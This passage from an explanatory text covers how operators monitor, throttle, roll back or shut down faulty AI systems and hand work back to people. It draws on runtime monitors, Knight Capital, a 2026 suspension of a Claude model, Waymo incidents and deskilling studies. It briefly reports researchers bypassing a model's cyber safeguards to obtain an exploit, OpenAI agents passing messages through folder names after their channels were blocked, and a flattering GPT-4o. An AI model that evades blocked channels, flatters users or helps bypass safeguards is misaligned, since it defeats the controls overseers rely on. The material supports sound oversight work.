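Sha gave the example of the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight controller had a backup based on the older, well-tested control laws of the 747. In a car with AI, the complex controller would be the learned driving model, and the simple one might only brake in a straight line.

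The difficult part is deciding when to switch. Let *R* be the set of recoverable states, meaning those from which the simple controller can still reach a safe state. Let *τ* be the longest time for which the complex controller could remain in effect if the monitor leaves it in charge now. This includes the wait until the next check and the time the switch takes. The monitor should switch unless

every state the system could reach within *τ* is in *R*

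This condition assumes that the AI will do the worst thing physically possible during that time, so the monitor doesn't need to predict or understand what the AI will actually do.

For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the condition becomes a braking distance. Let *d* be the distance to the obstacle, *v* the car's speed, *a* the hardest it can accelerate and *b* the rate at which it can brake. The monitor should switch when

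*d* ≤ *vτ* + ½*aτ*² + (*v* + *aτ*)² / (2*b*)

The first two terms give the distance the car covers before the brakes take hold, if the AI accelerates as hard as it can. The last term gives the distance it then needs to stop. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), can accelerate at 2 m/s² and brake at 6 m/s², and *τ* is half a second. The car could cover 10.25 metres and reach 21 metres per second before braking, then need another 36.75 metres to stop. The monitor should therefore switch at 47 metres.

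A designer who forgot the half-second would set the switch at 33.3 metres, the braking distance from 20 metres per second, and in the worst case the car would hit the obstacle at about 46 km/h. Road conditions matter even more. If a wet road halves the braking rate, the switching distance rises to 84 metres. If the sensors can detect obstacles only within 60 metres, the car has to stay below about 60 km/h on that wet road for the guarantee to hold.

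Simplex is useful during a repair because engineers can retrain the complex controller repeatedly without verifying the simple one again. But its guarantee depends on the accuracy of the monitor's information. If the monitor relies on the same camera software as the AI, it will miss the obstacles that the AI misses, so it needs a separate source such as radar. Simplex also protects only against dangers that engineers included when they defined *R*. A monitor that checked only the distance to obstacles would have let Waymo's cars enter an empty construction lane.

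Language models are harder to fit into this design because nobody has an equation for when a conversation becomes unrecoverable. An agent's actions are sometimes easier to fit. For example, the company with the forged invoices could treat every state before the bank releases the money as recoverable, and have a simple program hold any payment to a new account until a person approves it.

### Handing a vehicle to a remote operator

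Braking prevents a collision but may leave a car stuck in traffic. Many operators of driverless vehicles therefore use runtime monitors, programs that check a system as it works, to alert a person in a control room. A monitor might send an alert when two sensors give conflicting readings, when the car cannot find a permitted route, or when the car is about to leave its *operational design domain*, the conditions of road, weather, speed and task in which it is approved to operate.

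A remote operator may drive the car by watching video and steering. In remote assistance, the other common arrangement, the operator answers a question or suggests a path while the car controls its steering and brakes. Remote driving is more sensitive to the connection. If the video and the steering command together add half a second of delay, a car moving at 20 metres per second travels an extra 10 metres before it responds to what the operator sees.

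A remote operator therefore can't replace the automatic brake. The car should first slow down or stop, then signal the operator for help, and move to a safe state by itself if nobody responds or the connection fails.

Operators also have to plan for many cars calling for help at once. Suppose 3,000 cars are driving and each calls once every 10 hours, for two minutes. That is 300 calls an hour, enough to occupy 10 people continuously. Suppose 20 are on duty. If a power cut turns off the traffic lights and 600 cars call at nearly the same time, the last car will wait about an hour, so it needs to be able to wait somewhere safe. A separate problem is that the person who answers may not be ready to take over.

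### When a rollback works

Software operators can often restore service sooner by rolling back to an earlier version. They need a version with a good record and everything it ran with, including its prompt, settings and tools. That version also has to work with current data and systems. Suppose the new version of the invoice agent began storing amounts in cents and the old one reads them as dollars. After a rollback, the agent would pay $50,000 for a $500 invoice. Engineers can avoid this by keeping new data readable by both versions until they are sure they won't need the old one.

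A rollback doesn't help if the hazard is new. For example, if builders start marking roadworks in an unfamiliar way, an earlier version of the driving software may handle them no better. A rollback also fails if the old version has the same flaw. OpenAI found this when it withdrew a flattering version of GPT-4o and the version it restored was also flattering. Engineers can often check for this by running the inputs that caused the failure through the old version before they restore it.

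### Knight Capital's failed reversal

In August 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital tried to undo an update during an emergency and spread the fault to more of its servers. Knight lost more than $460 million, even though the fault was in ordinary code, which engineers can correct directly, rather than in a learned model.

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traces the loss to a function called Power Peg. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying most of its findings. Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Power Peg had once done part of this work, using a counter to tell when a customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter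 to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would keep sending orders indefinitely if activated.

In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the yes-or-no order flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last one, and nobody checked.

On 1 August, flagged orders reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg. Over about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, roughly 1,500 a second. As soon as the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up. The account where it appeared had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop trading. The monitoring tool did not display limits or send alerts, and its figures fell behind when trading was heavy.

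Knight had no procedure for halting the router and had given its technicians no clear guidance on when to disconnect it. They looked for the fault while the router continued to trade. In one attempted fix, they uninstalled the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers still contained Power Peg and incoming orders still carried the flag, so the seven servers began to malfunction in the same way as the eighth.

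Removing the latest update was a reasonable guess, since the trouble had begun on the first day of the programme Knight had written it for. But the old version had been harmless only because no orders carried the flag. To roll back safely, Knight would also have had to stop accepting flagged orders. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the trouble without Knight having to diagnose it.

Staff also missed a chance to act before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

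Stopping the router did not bring Knight to a safe state. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of 80 stocks and sold short about $3.15 billion of 74 others, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them later. Gains and losses on the two sides would largely have offset each other if the whole market had moved, but individual stocks move separately. Knight had also moved some prices itself. In 37 stocks it accounted for more than half of the trading while the price changed by more than 10%, so it had probably bought many shares at inflated prices and sold others too cheaply. The final loss was about 7% of the combined positions.

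The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement, its first enforcement action under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access. The trading loss was much larger, averaging about $10 million for every minute the router stayed connected.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government caused a much larger service to stop within hours. On 9 June Anthropic had released two language models built on the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was publicly available and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners working on cyber defence.

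At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. An American official confirmed to Bloomberg that the directive came from the Commerce Department (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The department used export controls, which raised legal questions about whether such controls can govern access to an AI model (Ghaffary and Eastland, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*).

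An operator that can't tell one group of users from another has to cut off more access than the danger requires. The directive did not cover Americans, but they lost access too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it could comply immediately only by suspending both models for everyone.

Anthropic's other models stayed in service, so users still had a chatbot. am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), an Estonian news report, says new sessions moved to the user's default model or to Claude Opus 4.8. Open Fable 5 sessions ended with an error. Requests to Fable 5 from other companies' software failed, and Anthropic advised developers to switch to another model.

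The stop also had to reach companies that resell access. According to a notice copied in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), Anthropic asked Amazon's cloud service AWS to revoke access for all users in all regions. The web host Netlify also offered the model through its own gateway. Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026) records a notice, posted about 11 hours after the directive arrived, that requests were failing. Netlify marked the incident resolved on 15 June, more than two weeks before the model came back.

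The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and prompted it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, and that such a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that the same standard would halt almost every new release in the industry.

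Anthropic later tested other models and said that several, including Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. If so, moving users to Opus 4.8 did not remove the behaviour in Amazon's report. The suspension could still have prevented harm if the bypass had led to the more dangerous abilities that Fable 5 shares with Mythos 5. Anthropic says the bypass did not, but the company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and officials had to decide before the investigation was complete.

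The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and public access returned on 1 July. Some American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. Anthropic's remedy was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and responses for signs of danger. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases.

When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. This resembles Simplex, in which a monitor switches to a less capable system, but here both the monitor and the backup are learned models that nobody has verified the way engineers can verify a braking controller. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

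## Handing the work back to people

When Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5, its users could switch to another model, but in many jobs only a person can take over from a faulty AI.

Suppose an AI system that assigns ambulances to emergency calls starts sending them to the wrong addresses, and a dispatcher takes over. She needs to know where every ambulance is and which callers are still waiting. She also needs a working map, a phone line and the authority to give orders. She has to decide quickly enough to help the patients, and she must have done the job recently enough to do it well. If any of these conditions isn't met, switching off the AI could make matters worse.

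Designers have the most influence over the dispatcher's means to act. In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) argues that people need more than an emergency stop, which ends the whole process. An interface should show them the relevant part of the process, suggest possible interventions, and let them start, finish or undo an intervention quickly. The dispatcher might pause the AI for a minute, assign one ambulance herself, or temporarily forbid the AI to send ambulances out of a district.

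Herrmann wants interventions to end automatically, so that nobody has to remember to switch the automation back on. That suits a driver who pauses automatic parking while children walk past. An automatic ending would be dangerous during a repair, because the faulty AI would regain control before anyone had fixed it. An override for a known fault should last until an authorised person ends it.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

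*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why people often struggle to take over from a machine. It deals mainly with industrial plants where computers handled routine control and human operators watched for trouble. Designers automated the tasks they knew how to automate and left the rest to the operators, who therefore got the hardest cases and little practice at the easy ones.

Physical skills fade without use, so an operator who has spent years watching a computer run a plant may control the plant like a beginner. He may overshoot, correct too far and overshoot again, where a practiced operator would change the output with a few well-timed adjustments. He may also be unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from his own last correction.

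Knowledge also fades without use, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute for practice. Even an operator who remembers the plant perfectly needs to know its current state. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator responding to a sudden alarm doesn't have that time and has to act on very little information.

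Asking operators to watch more carefully doesn't solve this. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happened. Alarms help, but somebody has to notice when they stop working.

Operators usually take over because something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual when they have less. The most reliable automation may require the most spending on training, because its operators rarely get to practise on real faults. Bainbridge thought that only an automatic response would work for failures that develop within seconds, and that engineers should not build the plant if they could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

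In her paper, she argues from earlier experiments and industrial experience, without measuring how quickly skill fades or how often takeovers fail. She also suspected that the automated plants of her time relied on former manual operators, whose skills the next generation would not have.

### How quickly drivers take over

Researchers have measured takeovers most often in cars. They define *takeover time* as the time from a request to take control, or from a hazard that requires it, to the driver's first action. In a typical experiment, a volunteer in a driving simulator may read or play a game while the automation drives. A warning then sounds, for example because two crashed cars are blocking the lane, and the researchers record how long the volunteer takes to brake, steer or press a button.

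In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 520 average takeover times from 129 studies, nearly all of which used simulators. They compared conditions within each study, looked for correlations across studies, and then fitted a statistical model that used both kinds of information. The comparisons within studies give the clearest evidence of cause and effect because the original experimenters changed one condition and kept the others the same.

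| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Having closed eyes beforehand* | +1.19 s |
| Doing a visual task with hands free | +0.29 s |
| Being able to anticipate the request* | −0.54 s |
| Taking over for the second time in the experiment | −1.00 s |
| Getting a sound instead of only a visual warning* | −1.41 s |

*Based on five or fewer studies.

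Takeover time averaged 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in low-urgency ones. Drivers with more time used some of it to check their mirrors or adjust their seats, so a longer takeover time does not necessarily mean a driver was less able. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age.

Real drivers could be slower than these volunteers. Most of the studies put the same people through several conditions, and one earlier takeover made them about a second faster. A driver whose car has driven itself without trouble for six months has not had that practice.

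A driver may also start braking or steering before having effective control of the car. Zhang and colleagues point to experiments in which drivers with little time reacted quickly but braked or steered dangerously. A fast takeover can therefore be a sign that the driver is handling an emergency badly.

Averages also give little information about the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier review that judged less than 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and another that judged that 10 seconds seemed adequate. They warn that their analysis cannot establish a safe limit, partly because crashes may depend on very rare cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep. If cars make 10,000 requests a day and drivers answer 99.9% of them within 10 seconds, 10 requests a day get no answer in time, and those cars have to reach a safe state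 by themselves.

Later studies have looked more closely at what the driver was doing before taking over. *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers’ takeover time*, a meta-analysis of 42 papers, sorts these activities by the demands they place on sight, hearing, movement and thought.

A company that wants its staff to take over from an AI agent should take no reassurance from these figures. A driver can see the road as soon as she looks up, but an accountant who inherits 300 half-finished payments first has to work out what the agent did and why. The 15 to 30 minutes that plant operators allowed themselves may therefore be a better guide than 3 seconds.

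### Do doctors lose skill when they use AI?

Some of the most direct evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

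Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They worked at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. From then on, a random schedule determined which days the AI was on. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after, leaving out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the AI arrived.

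Doctors working without AI found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies before AI was introduced (226 of 795) and in 22.4% afterwards (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. If the drop is real, a clinic that performs 500 colonoscopies while its AI is under repair would miss adenomas in about 30 patients that the same doctors would have found before AI was introduced.

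The study was observational, and its random schedule does not make the comparison between the two periods random. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first. With more work, doctors may have hurried, and the researchers had no data on how long each examination took. The two centres with the highest rates at the start had the largest falls, as one would expect if their early results had been unusually good by chance.

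Doctors using the AI in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, also below the original 28.4%. This could mean that the later patients had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues instead conclude that trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance has already declined.

Lack of practice probably doesn't explain the fall, because the doctors still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that people who get used to relying on AI become less motivated and focused when they have to decide alone. If so, regular work without AI may not be enough to prevent such a fall.

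Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed that doctors may shift their attention from spotting growths to other tasks, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong, as it is during a repair. Replying to van de Sande and colleagues and other critics, three of the study's researchers described it as hypothesis-generating rather than definitive.

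*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skill in this way. A Norwegian trial points in the other direction. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

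Experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of colonoscopies before using AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For inexperienced doctors the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change between the periods before and after AI use in either group.

The Norwegian trial is the better model of a shutdown, because the doctors lost the AI entirely rather than on randomly chosen days. For experienced doctors, its results are hard to reconcile with a decline as large as the Polish estimate, but a smaller one is possible. The trial would have missed any decline in finding polyps under 5 millimetres, however, and three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the last period. In both studies the doctors had used AI for months rather than years. Neither study can show what would happen to doctors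 who had trained with AI from the start, who correspond to Bainbridge's next generation.

### When a thousand cars ask for help

A skilled person with good controls can still be too busy to help. Suppose a robotaxi company has 20 remote operators, each of whom clears one request a minute, and 1,000 cars send requests for help over 10 minutes. The operators clear 200 requests in that time, and the remaining 800 take another 40 minutes. If the operators answer requests in order, the average car waits about 20 minutes and the last one waits 40.

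More generally, suppose cars send *λ* requests a minute for *T* minutes, and *N* operators each clear *μ* requests a minute. If requests arrive faster than the operators can clear them,

backlog = (*λ* − *Nμ*) × *T*

time to clear it = backlog / (*Nμ*)

The company would not see this problem on an ordinary day. If cars normally send 10 requests a minute, the operators are idle half the time, and the company may even think it employs too many of them.

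With 40 operators, the backlog would reach 600 and take 15 minutes to clear. The company could also clear its backlog in 15 minutes by keeping 20 operators and halving the number of requests, which is probably cheaper if many of the requests are unnecessary.

The queue gets much worse if cars request help repeatedly. Suppose every traffic light in the city is out and each car sends another request five minutes after an operator releases it. The operators release 20 cars a minute, so only about 100 cars are moving at any time. The other 900 wait about 45 minutes each, and the queue never clears. The company then has to take cars off the road.

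### The San Francisco power cut

A power failure in San Francisco on Saturday 20 December 2025 affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Traffic lights went dark, and several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but occasionally send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. If they had requested confirmation at one in ten, staff would have received more than 700 extra requests. Waymo acknowledges that a spike in requests created a backlog and that slow responses added to the congestion.

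Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) calls the staff who answer these requests remotely "fleet response" agents. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks. Waymo blames the delays on the number of requests, but the loss of a network could have slowed some responses too. A single event can therefore increase the demand for human help and cut the connection people use to provide it.

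Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. The company told Fortune (2025) that most passengers had finished their trips before then.

The stalled cars also got in the way of emergency services. According to a summary by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, officials at a later city hearing discussed at least three such cases. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. Waymo apologised, and said the surge in requests had also slowed its answers on the hotline that police and firefighters use. City officials and the company agreed that operators rely too much on emergency crews to move disabled cars.

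Some robotaxis were blocking others, which made the streets harder to clear, according to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre at Stanford University. Staff may have to free a particular car before others can move, so answering requests in the order they arrive can waste time.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. That is fair, since the cars asked for help as Waymo had designed them to. But better software could have reduced the number of requests, and Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about regional power cuts. Missy Cummings of George Mason University told Insurance Journal that the incident showed remote assistance needs to be regulated. Regulators could, for instance, require operators to show how many simultaneous requests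 their staff can handle.

### What a credible drill tests

An organisation can find out whether its people are able to take over by switching off the AI and watching them try. For the ambulance service, a credible drill would test several things:

- Triggers. The service should write down the conditions for switching off the AI, such as losing the ambulances' locations or repeatedly reversing its own assignments. A dispatcher's well-founded suspicion should also count.
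- Authority. The dispatcher or supervisor on duty should be able to act without first calling a manager or the software's supplier. Observers can create a trigger without warning and time the response.
- Manual tools. The maps, phone lists and records of open calls must work without the AI. Observers should also switch off less obvious functions, such as software that sorts alarms by urgency.
- Quality of control. The clock should run until dispatchers are sending the right ambulances at an acceptable speed, rather than until somebody gives the first order.
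- Staffing. The night shift and recent recruits should take part, and the number of calls should match a bad day.

Some people concerned with AI safety have proposed a more demanding test, in which an institution must run for 72 hours without AI, under stress and at short notice. That period covers nine eight-hour shifts, so an institution can't pass by relying on its best team. The test also exposes problems that a one-hour exercise would miss, such as fatigue and a growing backlog.

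But many repairs take much longer than 72 hours. Claude Fable 5 was out of service for 18 days, and Waymo kept its cars off freeways for 37 days in 2026. Suppose the AI lets 12 dispatchers do the work of 18. During an outage, the 12 can cover the work by working 12 hours a day instead of 8. They might manage that for three days, but probably not for five weeks. An organisation that passes the 72-hour test also needs a plan for hiring help or reducing the service before its staff are exhausted.

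Other organisations don't need to last that long. A robotaxi company can park its cars if people have other ways to travel, so it should practise clearing the streets. A hospital can postpone some routine examinations but can't close its emergency department. The length of a drill should depend on how long a repair is likely to take and which work can't wait.

A live drill can harm people if the staff perform badly. The ambulance service could start with a discussion, move on to simulated calls, and only then switch off the AI during a quiet shift, keeping it ready to resume.

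Operators also need to practice their skills between drills. Bainbridge suggested that they control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or use a simulator if that isn't practical. The main cost is staff time. If each of 40 dispatchers spends one shift a month on manual practice, the service pays for 480 shifts a year, the work of about two full-time employees.

Practising on real cases can also harm the public. Suppose a clinic performs 4,000 colonoscopies a year and does 1 in 20 of them without AI to keep its doctors in practice. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. With that difference, doctors would miss adenomas in about 16 more patients a year across the 200 colonoscopies done without AI. Even if the practice prevented the whole 6-point loss seen in Poland, it would make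 up for those 16 patients only if AI failures affected about 270 colonoscopies a year, or three and a half weeks of the clinic's work.

The case for practising on patients is therefore weak unless the AI fails often or helps much less than those trials suggest. It is weaker still if the Norwegian trial is right and there is little loss to prevent. Practising on a simulator avoids harm to patients, and Bainbridge thought even a primitive one could teach the basic behaviour of a process. Learning to react quickly and accurately requires a realistic simulator, which costs more. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she recommended teaching operators general strategies rather than responses to particular failures.

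## Ways to restrict an AI while the repair is prepared

People can rarely do all of an AI's work for the weeks a repair takes, so operators often keep the AI running under a throttle. The throttle should block the dangerous part of the AI's work and allow the rest.

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes five ways a developer can restrict a large AI model after releasing it. The developer can limit who uses the model, how often it acts, what it can do or what people may use it for, or can shut it down. These measures work only while the developer controls access, because anyone can run a copy without the limits once the model's parameters are public. Operators of agents and vehicles also restrict them by requiring a person to approve each action or by narrowing the conditions in which the system may operate (its operational design domain).

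### Limits on users

A developer can block particular people, or everyone except those on an approved list. Either takes minutes if the service already checks accounts. Blocking suits misuse by a few identifiable people, such as a gang using a chatbot to write scam emails. It doesn't help with a fault that affects everyone, like the flattery in GPT-4o.

Blocked users can open new accounts or reach the model through another company's product. Limiting access to approved customers is harder to get around, but it fails if attackers take over an approved account. In a hypothetical scenario by O'Brien and colleagues, attackers use a leaked model to get past the safeguards of a more capable one. The developer considers keeping the service open to approved customers, but shuts it down completely because the attackers could hack into those customers' accounts.

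### Rate limits

A rate limit caps the number of requests or actions in a given period. Engineers can impose one by changing a setting, even if they don't know what causes the fault.

O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that raises the number of prompts customers may send each hour. The change makes autonomous agents practical, and somebody uses them to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except safety-critical customers on an approved list, such as emergency services. It lifts the limit several months later, after identifying the culprits and adding other safeguards.

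A rate limit reduces the number of errors but not the harm that each one does:

expected daily harm = *n* × *q* × *h*

Here *n* is the number of actions a day, *q* is the probability that an action is wrong, and *h* is the average harm from a wrong one. Suppose the agent that pays invoices makes 1,000 payments a day, 1 in 500 goes to a fraudster, and the average fraudulent payment is $5,000. The company loses an average of $10,000 a day. A cap of 100 payments a day reduces the average loss to $1,000, but the agent could still send a fraudster $2 million in a single payment, so the company has to limit the size of payments too. If it allows 100 payments a day of at most $1,000 each, it can't lose more than $100,000 in a day.

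Rate limits are most useful when a system works much faster than people can react. If Knight Capital had limited its faulty router to one trade a second, the router would have made 2,700 trades instead of more than 4 million. However, a limit that low would probably have severely disrupted the firm's normal business too.

People can get around a per-account limit if they can open many accounts. Under a limit of 50 prompts an hour, someone with 200 accounts can send 10,000. An agent might also put 100 payments into one file, which a badly designed gateway would count as a single action. Even a limit that can't be evaded may stop the work of an honest customer who needs a thousand prompts without hindering an attacker who needs only ten.

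Reducing a model's computing power is a cruder way to slow it down, and is one of the graduated measures in the AI Kill Switch Act. If the model handles fewer requests as a result, the effect is the same as a rate limit. If each answer just takes longer, the agent still pays the forged invoices, only later. A delay can help people who need to act before the AI does, for example to repair a security flaw before the AI exploits it. In a self-driving car, less computing power could be dangerous, because the car would travel further before it responded to what its cameras detect.

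### Limits on capabilities and uses

If a fault affects only one function, the operator can turn that function off. A hospital whose AI writes good letters but miscalculates drug doses can disable the dose calculator and keep using the AI for letters. Developers of language models can also limit how much text a model considers at once, stop customers from training their own versions, or prevent an agent from setting itself new goals. They can filter the output for dangerous material such as malware or the genetic sequences of viruses.

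Engineers can disconnect a tool in minutes, but a new filter may take days or weeks to build and test. O'Brien and colleagues also list removing a dangerous ability through further training, but that is a repair and needs the same testing as any other. They add that training guided by human feedback, a common method, steers a model away from dangerous outputs without removing its ability to produce them.

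These limits fail when the AI or its user finds another route to the same result. After OpenAI blocked the routes its agents had used to communicate, the agents wrote messages in folder names. A filter that recognises malware may miss it if the user requests the code in harmless-looking pieces. A limit can also cause new errors. If a model can process less text at once, it may no longer have access to a warning near the start of a long task.

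Limiting what a model may be used for makes sense when its fault is tolerable in some settings and dangerous in others. A model that invents one fact in 50 may be good enough for writing pub quizzes but not for advising patients. The developer can ban medical use in a day, but it often can't see what customers do with the answers. Some will mislead the developer about their use, and others may have built the model into a product years ago and never read the notice. O'Brien and colleagues recommend writing the developer's right to impose restrictions into customers' contracts beforehand, so that a sudden restriction does not start a legal dispute.

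### Full shutdown

Operators need to shut a system down when they can't confine a fault to particular users, functions or uses. This is an override rather than a throttle. The developer may withdraw the model, cut the power, or destroy the model. The developer may also promise not to release the model again until independent reviewers approve.

Shutting a model down becomes harder as more people depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because it posted toxic messages, and Meta withdrew Galactica after three days because it made things up. O'Brien and colleagues point out that other businesses had not had time to build much on either model. Shutting down a widely used model could break its customers' products, and in some industries people could die. The researchers therefore recommend that developers arrange fallbacks in advance, especially for safety-critical customers.

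### Approval for each action

A gateway can hold each of an agent's actions until a person approves it. This restriction takes effect immediately if the gateway already exists, although finding enough reviewers may take longer. Human approval suits actions that are infrequent, harmful if wrong, and easy for a person to check.

If each review takes two minutes, checking 1,000 payments a day would take over 33 hours, which is more than four full-time employees could do. If reviewers check only payments to new accounts and payments above $1,000, and there are 50 of these a day, one person can finish in less than two hours.

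Reviewers also miss things. If 1 invoice in 500 is forged, they approve hundreds of genuine ones before they see a forgery, and they may start approving everything without reading it. A payment can also look harmless on its own. If an agent splits $18,000 into 20 payments of $900 to an existing supplier, none of them reaches a reviewer who sees only payments above $1,000.

A person can't approve each action of a system that acts within fractions of a second. In *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes*, Manheim (2018) argues that speed is a large part of why people use AI, so waiting for a person at every decision often defeats the purpose. But he thinks machine learning still needs some human involvement, because it can fail when circumstances change or when someone deliberately feeds it misleading data.

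### Dynamic safety envelopes

Manheim looks for a compromise between two existing kinds of limit. One is an envelope, a range of behavior that engineers can prove safe. For example, a self-driving car may drive in any way that leaves it able to stop in time if the car ahead brakes as hard as possible. If every car obeys a full set of such rules, provably none will collide. This approach works only where engineers fully understand how the system and its surroundings behave.

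The other kind is a circuit breaker, like the rules that limit how far a share price may move. Setting one doesn't require understanding the market, but it gives a much weaker guarantee because traders can still manipulate prices within the limit.

A *dynamic safety envelope* is a set of limits that software enforces at machine speed and people revise more slowly. Manheim's example is an AI that bans automated propaganda accounts and learns from live data. An opponent could send messages designed to make it ban innocent people, so separate software watches for sudden changes in how the propaganda accounts behave. If it finds one, the system stops itself or leaves the new data out of its training until a person reviews it. The reviewer can take time to compare other sources because the suspicious data can't influence the AI in the meantime.

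The company with the invoice agent could apply the same idea. Its gateway would check every payment against limits on size, recipient and daily total, which takes milliseconds. If the share of payments to new accounts suddenly rose from 2% to 10%, the gateway would lower the limits automatically. Staff would then find out whether the cause was fraud or a batch of new suppliers. Only staff should be able to raise the limits again, so that a software error delays payments instead of exposing the company to more fraud.

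The limits are weak against gradual change, because a fraudster who adds one new account a week never causes a sudden jump. They also fail when the software doesn't detect a danger that develops faster than people can revise the limits. Manheim proposed the design without testing it, knew of no existing system of this class in 2018, and called the design essentially a stopgap. He also suggested that a regulator or an industry body could control the limits, which could help when the company running the AI would bear little of the loss.

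### Waymo's flooded roads

Narrowing the operational design domain means restricting the conditions in which an AI works, without changing how it behaves in the conditions still allowed. An operator might keep a naval drone out of shipping lanes, or keep robotaxis off certain roads when it rains. The restriction takes effect as soon as every machine has the new map or rule. It suits faults that appear in conditions the operator can recognise in advance. It can fail when the information about those conditions is wrong. For example, a drone that navigates by satellite may stray into a shipping lane if somebody jams the signal.

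Waymo used this kind of throttle after heavy rain in San Antonio on 20 April 2026. An empty car came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road, detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and drove in anyway. The flood washed it into Salado Creek, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026).

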